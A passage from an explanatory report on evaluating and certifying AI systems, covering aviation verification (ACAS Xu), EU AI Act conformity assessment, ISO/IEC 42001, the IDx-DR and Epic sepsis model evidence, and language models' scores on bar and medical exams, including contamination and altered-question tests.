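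The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started from individual cases instead. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing a program that needed much more computation. Collins chose this function because it is only level D and the pilot makes the decision. It gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the two agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules. The precedent is modest, but it let the FAA learn about the evidence while little was at stake. On the European side, EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* comes from a research project to find practical methods for meeting the learning-assurance requirements.

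### What the ACAS Xu proofs cover

Mathematicians can sometimes do better than sampling. The usual example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too big for many aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table using less than 3 megabytes. The networks were experimental but have become a standard test for verification methods.

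Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two speeds. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft are at the same height determine which of the 45 networks to use. The network then scores five options (no alert, or a weak or strong turn to either side), and the drone follows the one with the lowest score.

Testing 100 values of each input would take 10 billion trials per network and still leave gaps. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues instead asked whether *any* input within a given range could produce the wrong advice. Each of the network's 300 units adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Once you know which units are passing on a total, the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can in principle solve exactly. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations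 of such units, or about 10⁹⁰, so the method tries to rule out large groups of them without examining each one.

It produced three kinds of result. For one network, it proved that if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is always a strong right turn. For another, it was supposed to confirm that after a weak left turn, with the aircraft far apart in height, the advice would be either to continue the turn or to stop it, but it found an exception. For a third property, it ran out of time.

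A successful proof covers infinitely many situations, including all those between any two test cases, which no number of simulated flights could do. A counterexample is also useful because it can be added to the training data for retraining, as EASA suggests.

But the proof applies only to the ranges the researchers entered. "Near and approaching from the left" meant a distance of 250 to 400 feet and a heading that varied by less than a third of a degree. More importantly, the proof covers only the network's advice at one moment. Whether the drone avoids a collision also depends on how quickly it turns, what the other aircraft does, whether the sensors are right, and what the network advises a second later. Julian and Kochenderfer addressed part of this problem in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) by analysing whole sequences of advice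 and movement, but their results depend on assumptions about how the aircraft can manoeuvre.

ACAS Xu is also unusually easy to write requirements for, because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, whereas nobody can write a formula that describes every image containing a runway. Proofs about camera systems tend to show that small changes to one particular photograph will not change the system's answer. In its 2024 paper, EASA judged formal methods, the general name for such proofs, to be promising but "limited to local evaluations".

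### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies process assurance to "high-risk" systems in many fields. Some are part of products, such as certain lifts, that already need an outside safety check under EU law. Others have sensitive uses listed in the Act, including hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and policing. Before selling such a system, its maker must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements.

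The maker must compile a technical file and keep it for ten years. The file describes the system's purpose and design, where the training data came from, and how they were labelled and cleaned. It also contains the test methods and signed test reports, the known risks, the expected accuracy (including for particular groups of people), the arrangements for human oversight, and a plan for monitoring the system after sale. The system must keep logs automatically, and the maker must have a quality management system with written procedures for design, testing, data and incidents.

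| Type of system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring or credit scoring | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Listed biometric uses, such as remote face recognition | The maker, if it has fully applied the EU's official standards; otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| Parts of products that already need an outside check | The outside body that checks the product | 2 August 2028 |

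Member states authorise the outside assessors, called "notified bodies", which examine the technical file and the quality management system and can demand further tests or carry out their own. The original Act's dates were August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. Lawmakers postponed them in 2026, largely because the official standards were not ready, and the EU Council gave its final approval in June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. Medical devices follow both their own rules and the Act. Aviation is mostly outside the procedure, but the Act obliges the EU to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, which led to NPA 2025-07.

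For most of the listed uses, no outsider has to examine the system before it goes on sale. A company that makes software for ranking job applicants checks its own file, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark also used on toys and electrical appliances, and registers the system in an EU database. Authorities can inspect the file later and impose fines. California treats driverless cars similarly, except that its officials read a description of the safety case before they grant a permit.

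The Act does not set a minimum accuracy either. It requires an "appropriate" level, which the maker chooses and defends. A single figure could hardly suit both exam marking and face recognition, but two makers of hiring software could choose quite different error rates and both declare conformity.

The Act is stricter about updates than California's rules. It requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. A change does not count as substantial if the maker described it and assessed its effects at the start, even if the system makes the change by learning in use. EASA currently accepts no systems that learn in use.

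### ISO/IEC 42001

A company can also obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It specifies an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to handle AI. The company must assess risks and effects on people, assign someone to deal with them, keep records, audit itself and correct what it finds. Independent auditors usually issue the certificate for three years and check the company every year.

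The certificate covers the company rather than any one product. Auditors of the company behind the letter-sorting program would look for a procedure for assessing the risk of handwritten letters, and for evidence that the staff had followed it. They would not themselves measure the program's accuracy on those letters. Customers can easily mistake the certificate for a statement about accuracy when the logo appears on a product's website.

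An audit of the company can stay valid for longer than a test of the program, because the program may change every week while the procedure for deciding whether a change needs testing can stay the same for years. *AI Certification* (2021), a review of existing schemes by Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, similarly recommends building certificates around criteria that will last, such as training for developers, and revising the technical criteria as the technology changes. The review also found that the schemes of the time certified systems, people and organisations but not the management of processes, a gap that ISO/IEC 42001 has since filled.

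### Two ways a certificate can fail

Drawing on research into older certification schemes, Cihon and colleagues identify two common failures. A certificate holder may not do what the certificate stands for, or may do everything required without achieving the scheme's goal.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are an example of the first failure. They had official approval for their emissions, but their software detected the laboratory test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Process assurance is vulnerable to this failure because much of it consists of documents. A developer can write that the test images were independent when they came from the same flights as the training images, and an assessor who reads only the file will probably not notice. If the maker assesses itself, there may be no outside assessor.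 Unannounced audits and tests on data the developer has never seen help.

The Boeing 737 MAX is closer to the second failure. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. MCAS was ordinary software that did what its requirements specified, but the requirements rested on a wrong assumption. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and counter it within seconds, so it rated the failure in normal flight as "major", the level C category. Perfect tracing from requirement to code would not have revealed this error. Boeing also admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS, so the case also involves some of the first failure.

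EASA's plan to keep trained systems at level C or below protects passengers only if somebody has correctly judged how much harm a failure could do. That judgement includes a guess about how people will react. For example, a pilot who has come to trust a runway detector over hundreds of good landings may react slowly when it is wrong.

### Conditions that no test can sample

The reply to these criticisms is that process evidence covers conditions no test could sample. A tester is very unlikely to encounter the one combination of low sun, wet surface and faded markings that makes the runway detector fail, but an engineer who counts the images for each combination can see beforehand that the developer collected none for that one. The ACAS Xu proof rules out bad advice across a range of distances and speeds. A monitor that recognises unfamiliar scenes could hand control back to the pilot in a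 situation nobody on the project had imagined.

These are real advantages, and there is no alternative to this kind of evidence at the failure rates aviation requires. But an empty box in a table of images shows only that the developer doesn't know how the detector will behave there. The monitor for unfamiliar scenes is usually a trained system too, and can miss some of them. The argument that a careful process yields a safe product rests on experience. Airliners have flown for decades on conventional software written this way, and accidents caused by code that departed from its requirements have been very rare. Learning assurance has no comparable record yet, which is one of the reasons EASA gives for refusing levels A and B.

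Low-stakes systems could start to supply that record, because learning assurance produces predictions that engineers can check. If a developer calculates that an altitude adviser will be wrong in at most 1% of cases and will meet unfamiliar conditions on one flight in 500, a few years of recorded data will show whether both figures were right. If the predictions hold for many systems from different makers, regulators will have some grounds for trusting the method where failures are too rare to count.

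## Two medical devices tested in different ways

Medical software is easier to test by trial than aircraft parts, because its mistakes are common enough to count. If a program misreads the eyes of one patient in ten, a trial with a few hundred patients is enough to reveal that error rate. But the result depends on which patients the testers choose and how they decide the right answers.

IDx-DR is an AI system that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorised it in 2018 after a trial in the kind of clinic that would use it. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it in 2021, when University of Michigan researchers reported that it was far less accurate in their test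 than its maker had indicated.

### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye exams as often as they should. IDx-DR lets an ordinary clinic do the first check. A staff member photographs each eye twice, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or testing again in 12 months. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, IDx-DR was the first authorised device to make a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

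*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye before operated the camera after four hours of training. After each test, a certified photographer took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes and scanned the retina to measure its thickness. Three expert readers in Wisconsin graded these pictures by majority vote without knowing the software's answer, and their grade was treated as the correct answer. IDx, the software's maker, paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to the results until the data were final.

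The software had to detect disease that was "more than mild". For 819 people, both the software and the experts gave an answer.

| Software's answer | Had the disease | Did not have it |
|---|---|---|
| See a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Test again in 12 months | 25 | 556 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 173 of 198, or 87.4%. Specificity is the share of people without it who test negative, here 556 of 621, or 89.5%. After statistical adjustments, Abràmoff and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. They had set goals of 85% and 82.5% in advance, with advice from the FDA.

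The formal pass mark was lower than those goals. The trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the software passed easily, but its true sensitivity could still be a little below 85%.

An almost identical version had scored 97% in a laboratory study. Part of the drop came from a stricter answer key. The laboratory experts had graded the same flat photographs that the software analyzed, while the Wisconsin readers saw more than twice as much of the retina, in three dimensions. Novice operators also took worse pictures than professionals do. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye specialists, examining patients directly, caught only 33%, 34% or 73% of cases by the same standard. Those studies involved different patients, so the comparison is rough.

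The software did better on disease that threatened sight. It flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed such disease, and 47 of the 51 the experts identified when they also used the thickness scans.

### Who was missing from the results

The trial excluded people with persistent blurred vision, vision loss or floaters, and people who had already had treatment for retinal disease. Its results therefore apply to patients who have no symptoms.

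The main analysis left out 81 of the 900 people enrolled. Eight did not finish the procedures, 40 had no complete expert grade, and the software rejected the photographs of the other 33. If the software had been wrong about all 40 people without a complete grade, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still enough to pass.

Ten of the 33 people with rejected photographs had the disease. Under the FDA's instructions, clinics retest or refer anyone who gets no result. If we count all 33 as referrals, the system sends 88% of people with the disease to a specialist and clears 86% of those without it.

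Cataracts caused much of the trouble with photographs. Black participants made up 34 of the 73 people (47%) who finished the procedures but had no full result, compared with 231 of the 819 (28%) who had one. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but in a simple comparison of those two shares, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand trials. The software may be equally accurate for everyone whose eyes it can read and still give some groups an answer less often.

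### The FDA's route and pre-approved updates

The FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of diabetic eye disease, almost exactly the group tested in the trial. Clinics may use it only with the camera model from the trial. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces the FDA's summary, includes a warning that the software does not screen for glaucoma. In the trial, 11 people had an enlarged cup in the optic disc, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software referred only five of them. A specialist might have noticed the other six, so a clinic should not treat IDx-DR as a full eye exam.

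A device maker can take one of three main routes to the American market. Under the 510(k) route, it shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no such equivalent. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, is for the riskiest devices. IDx-DR took the De Novo route. BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* reported that later devices of the same type could use the 510(k) route by showing equivalence to IDx-DR.

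The FDA attached conditions to the whole class of device. Makers must provide clinical results from the expected conditions of use, measure how much results vary between operators and cameras, and offer a training programme. They must also write a protocol that defines which changes to the device could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. California's rules for driverless cars have no such requirement for new versions of the software.

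The FDA can be slow to review an update. The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, submitted version 2.3 for clearance in September 2021, and the FDA took 269 days to clear it, according to the 510k Database. If an update fixes a fault, patients wait that long for the fix.

A "predetermined change control plan" can shorten the wait for changes to a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a maker describe the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

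For example, the maker of an eye-screening program might plan to retrain it every year on new photographs. The plan could require each version to reach 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity on 1,000 patients whose pictures the developers had never used. A version that fell below either threshold would not be used in clinics. A version that also looked for glaucoma would need its own submission because it would have a new purpose. The plan replaces repeated review with a test agreed in advance, so each new attempt would need fresh patients, just as a retrained runway detector needs fresh images.

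### IDx-DR in use

The product is now called LumineticsCore. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, its maker reports that over 1,000 clinics have deployed it and, unusually, accepts legal liability by contract. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a randomised trial, ACCESS, in which an autonomous AI system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye screening to 100%. This is a real benefit, because a test cannot help a patient who never takes it. But neither the number of clinics nor the completion rate measures how often the software is right in everyday use.

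Digital Diagnostics ran another trial when it changed the camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports this trial, which enrolled patients at eight primary-care sites in 2023 to test a successor with a cheaper, handheld camera. The new camera takes one picture of each eye instead of two and covers less of the retina, so the 2018 results could not establish the new system's accuracy.

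### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic Systems sells electronic medical records to more than half of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a sepsis model built from 405,000 patient encounters. The model calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

The usual measure of such a model is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

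The evaluation of Epic's sepsis model covered 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. With alerts set at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of those, or 12%, involved sepsis. The model missed the other 1,709, about two-thirds of all sepsis cases. Even if staff responded only to the first alert for each patient, they would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

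The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, though billing practices vary between hospitals, and it counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of little clinical value, and called for more regulation of clinical software.

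Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic objected to the researchers' low alert threshold and said hospitals need to tune the model first. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more patients. However, AUROC measures performance across all thresholds, so the choice of threshold can't explain a score of 0.63. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. That is a benefit, but it amounts to one such patient for every 38 flagged.

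### Why alerts are less reliable when a disease is rare

Sepsis affected about 7% of the Michigan stays, while 24% of the people in the IDx-DR analysis had eye disease. This matters because the share of alerts that are correct, called the positive predictive value, depends on how common the disease is:

share correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

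where prevalence is the share of people who have the disease. The table applies IDx-DR's observed sensitivity and specificity to groups of 1,000 people.

| People with the disease | Correct alerts | False alerts | Missed cases | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 210 | 80 | 30 | 72% |
| 190 | 166 | 85 | 24 | 66% |
| 50 | 44 | 99 | 6 | 31% |
| 10 | 9 | 104 | 1 | 8% |

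The software performs equally well in every row. As the disease becomes rarer, there are fewer sick people to flag correctly and more healthy people to flag by mistake.

The first two rows describe the trial itself. Partway through, Abràmoff and colleagues began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases to measure sensitivity. Of the 500 people recruited without this selection, 97 (19%) had the disease. A clinic with patients like these 500 should therefore expect about a third of its referrals to be unnecessary, compared with 27% in the trial.

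At a prevalence of 7%, about 39% of the alerts from a test as accurate as IDx-DR would be correct. The Epic model's alerts were correct 12% of the time, so the rarity of sepsis explains only part of its poor result. The model also caught a smaller share of patients with the condition it was testing for than IDx-DR did, and wrongly flagged a larger share of those without it.

### The revised sepsis model

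In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients, which they could not do with the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had all made this adjustment. For comparison, they set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases.

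| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold needed | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic had addressed several of the earlier criticisms, so outside testing probably helped improve the product, although only after years of use. In August 2025, according to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health organisations still used the original.

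The model was best at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct there than in Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common. The alert thresholds also differed widely between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

Even the 60% figure overstates the share of sepsis cases the model caught. The model cannot give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had not had one. These patients were 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

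The number of false alarms also depends on how staff use the scores. If they want to know whether a patient will develop sepsis in the next 12 hours, they must deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each real case. If they only want a list of patients to watch during the whole stay, the number falls to four to eight. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce interruptions, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false.

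Better prediction might not save lives. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from the Epic model. But staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which can lower the death rate even if nobody gets better treatment.

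### Why accuracy varies between hospitals

The table of 1,000 people holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, but they also vary, partly because some patients are harder to judge. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the original model with more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model performed worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick. A hospital with a lot of sepsis may therefore gain from its higher prevalence but lose from the model's weaker ability to distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it.

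Patients can differ almost as much within one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found that 95% of the clinical measurements studied were significantly linked to sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% were in intensive care. A single accuracy figure for the whole hospital can hide such differences between departments.

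Record-keeping matters because the model uses only what is in the record. Some hospitals take longer than others to do a blood count, which leaves more patients without a usable score. At the hospitals Dutta and colleagues studied, the model treated a blank oxygen entry as meaning the patient was breathing ordinary air. If a nurse forgot to record an oxygen mask, the patient would appear healthier in the model's data than they were.

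Doctors' actions can also make a model look better than it is. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) tested the original Epic model on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays. The model's AUROC was 0.87 using all scores up to discharge, but 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis. Also excluding scores from after doctors had started to act, for example by ordering antibiotics or a blood culture, lowered it to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The model used antibiotics as an input, so some of its apparent skill came from doctors already suspecting sepsis.

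The revised model does much better on this test. Wong and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 before doctors showed signs of recognising sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC did not drop when they used only scores from before an order for antibiotics or blood cultures, but fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped at the first order for lactate, another blood test for sepsis.

Finally, hospitals and researchers define sepsis differently. Dutta and colleagues ran the revised model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts and graded the same scores against three definitions of sepsis.

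| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11% |
| SEP-1 | Reports on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 | 7% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 | 6% |

The thresholds in the last column balance missed cases against false alarms. A company free to choose its definition after seeing these results could advertise an AUROC of 0.94. The IDx-DR trial prevented this by fixing the definition, the expert readers and the pass mark beforehand.

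### Should every hospital run its own test?

Health policy researcher Alon Bergman, who also favours licensing general-purpose medical AI, told the health economics institute Penn LDI that hospitals should treat local validation as "nonnegotiable". Wong and colleagues also recommend it. The argument is that a hospital can't tell from results elsewhere whether its own will resemble Michigan's or MetroHealth's. The case is stronger when a hospital adjusts the model to its own patients, because nobody else has tested that version.

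Mass General Brigham tested the model safely by scoring real patients for five and a half months without showing clinicians the scores, so alerts could not affect the results. When a model is already in use, they can, because two of the definitions of sepsis depend partly on whether a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders, it can help the patient meet the definition, which makes the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues tested the model in use, though they found no significant change in sepsis rates after its introduction.

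Small hospitals may not have enough patients for such a test. The Massachusetts study included two critical access hospitals, a federal category of small and mostly rural hospitals. Together they had 102 sepsis cases, or about 51 each. If the model caught 80% of the cases at one of them, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. Reducing it to five points would take

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246 cases,

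or more than two years of patients, by which time the hospital might have a new version of the software. Local training is even further out of reach. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 encounters for it, which one of these hospitals would need about 20 years to collect.

The test also needs staff who can extract the records, apply a definition of sepsis and check the results, and a small hospital may have nobody to spare. The model may work as well there as elsewhere. Its AUROC at the two small hospitals was 0.89, the same as for the whole system. But those hospitals were part of a large network that could do the testing for them.

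Independent hospitals could pool their patients if the hospitals are similar enough for a shared result to apply to each. Regulators could also require makers to test at small hospitals and publish the results for each type of hospital, so that buyers wouldn't each have to repeat the tests.

A small hospital could still make some simple checks itself. If its staff reviewed the records of 100 flagged patients and found sepsis in 11, they would know that the share of correct alerts was probably between about 6% and 19%. That is enough to decide whether nurses can cope with the false alarms. To learn how many patients with sepsis the model had missed, staff would also have to review the records of patients it had not flagged. Where only 1% of patients have sepsis, they might read hundreds of these records before finding one missed case.

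## Language models that pass professional exams

IDx-DR and the Epic Sepsis Model each do one job, so testers can count how often they get it wrong. A general-purpose language model will attempt almost any task a user can describe, and nobody can test all of them. Researchers have often given such models professional entry exams, because these already exist and come with answers and a pass mark. Some proposals to license AI as a clinician also make an exam the first step. Models now pass these exams easily, but a pass may be weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a person.

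### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the American test for new lawyers, with a score in about the top 10% of candidates. A group led by the law professor Daniel Martin Katz had given it the Uniform Bar Exam, in which 200 multiple-choice questions count for half the marks and eight pieces of writing for the rest. GPT-4 scored about 298 out of 400. Pass marks range from 260 to 272 depending on the state, according to Fast Company Middle East, so GPT-4 would have passed everywhere that uses the exam.

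In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) disputed OpenAI's estimate of GPT-4's percentile. Nobody publishes official percentiles for this exam, and OpenAI did not explain its estimate. A score near 300 does reach the 90th percentile on a chart for the February sitting in Illinois, but most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. The median score in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile against three other groups.

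| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row. To see why its rank falls, suppose 62 of every 100 first-time candidates score below GPT-4 and the bottom 30 fail. Of the 70 who pass, 32 score below GPT-4, which puts it at the 46th percentile of that group.

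VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that Katz's group rejected Martínez's conclusion. Once a candidate has passed, the exact rank hardly matters for a licence. It is more important that GPT-4 did much worse at writing than at multiple choice, because writing is closer to a lawyer's daily work. Martínez also found problems in how the group had graded the writing, so even the lower ranks are uncertain.

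Martínez had broader doubts about the exam as a measure of legal skill. It covers general principles rather than the law of any one state, and answering multiple-choice questions is unlike a lawyer's daily work. Human candidates sit the exam without books, while GPT-4 had been trained on so much text that it was in effect taking an open-book exam.

### Medical exam scores since GPT-4

GPT-4 is now old, and its successors would presumably do better on the bar exam. Newer models come close to full marks on medical exams. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four leading models from 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam. The models answered between 95.6% and 97.2% of them correctly.

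Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 14 models in September 2026. Most were smaller or freely downloadable models, not the strongest available. One test was MedQA, a public collection of questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), on which people need roughly 60% to pass. All 14 models passed, with scores between 67.5% and 94.7%. On MedBullets, a newer set of practice cases for the same exam, each model scored 5.5 to 16.2 points lower than on MedQA.

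### What a doctor's exam score predicts

An examiner who relies on a high score infers first that the candidate would also do well on other questions of the same kind, and second that a candidate who answers such questions well will do the job well. Specialists in testing call the second inference extrapolation, and Margolis and colleagues consider it especially important for the validity of licensing exams.

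There is some evidence that doctors' scores on licensing exams predict how well their patients do. *The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes* (2024) covered 196,881 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for five conditions, including heart failure and heart attacks. Patients whose doctors had higher USMLE scores were less likely to die in hospital and went home sooner. The USMLE programme said this strengthened the evidence that its exams assess skills essential to patient care.

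The effect was small, with higher exam scores associated with about 5% lower odds of death and about 1% shorter hospital stays. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a commentary on a medical blog, objected that teams treat hospital patients, which makes the outcome hard to attribute to one doctor's exam results. It also argued that other differences between doctors could explain the pattern.

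A separate study looked at doctors who had recently finished training in internal medicine. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *High board exam scores linked to reduced patient deaths*, patients of the quarter with the best specialty exam scores had an 8% lower death rate within seven days. Supervisors' overall ratings of the doctors during training showed no link with patients' outcomes. So a written exam can detect something that supervisors miss, or at least don't record.

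Written exams can predict how well doctors perform on a ward partly because medical knowledge helps them do the job. The score is probably also a rough guide to skills that doctors pick up along with the knowledge, such as taking a history or noticing when someone looks ill. A model can acquire the knowledge without those skills, so a correlation between exam scores and ward performance among doctors is weak evidence about models.

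### Leaked and altered questions

If a model has seen the questions before, its score is doubtful evidence of how well it would answer even similar questions. MedQA is public and widely copied online, so its questions may well be in the models' training data. Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs of this by showing each model only the answer choices and asking it to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four.

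Leaked questions are probably not the main reason for the high scores. Those models were about as accurate on the questions they could not reconstruct as on those they could. A simple calculation also suggests that memory can't explain most of a high score. Suppose a model scores 95 out of 100 and recites 25 of the answers from memory. It must still have answered 70 of the other 75 correctly, or 93%. The reconstruction test is imperfect, though, since a model might guess a question from distinctive answer choices, or remember an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

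The format of the questions seems to matter more. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the answer choices and asked for a free-text answer, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two largest falls were in the two models specialised for medicine. Blind guessing accounts for little of this. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest from four choices, its score is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.823,

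which gives *k* ≈ 0.76. Losing the lucky guesses would therefore cost about 6 points, and the actual fall was 31. Some of the rest probably comes from partial knowledge, which lets a model eliminate wrong choices without being able to name the right one. Some may come from questions that become vague when the choices are gone.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made a smaller change. They took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct answer to each with "None of the other answers". In one question, this replaced "Reassurance" as the right response to a patient. After a clinician checked whether the new option was correct, 68 questions remained. Six models then answered both versions of these questions.

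| Model | Original version | Altered version | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 9 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% | 38 |

Bedi and colleagues reasoned that the medicine had not changed, so a model that worked through each case should have scored the same. The two models that developers had trained to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest falls in score. All six models are now old, so the table can't show how large the problem is today.

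More recent results suggest that it has not disappeared. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, altered about 26,000 questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory staff. They replaced some correct answers as Bedi and colleagues had done, turned other questions into open-ended ones, and asked the models to pick out every true statement from a list. The best of 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28.4 points on the English versions and 31 on the Polish ones, although Lasik and colleagues found little evidence that questions had leaked.

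Part of that fall comes from stricter marking. A model got no credit for a list unless it identified exactly the right statements. If it judges each of five statements correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole list right only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. But the marking of open questions may have been lenient. Lasik and colleagues used another language model to mark them and compared its marks with those of medical experts on 743 answers. The experts accepted 220 and the model accepted 270.

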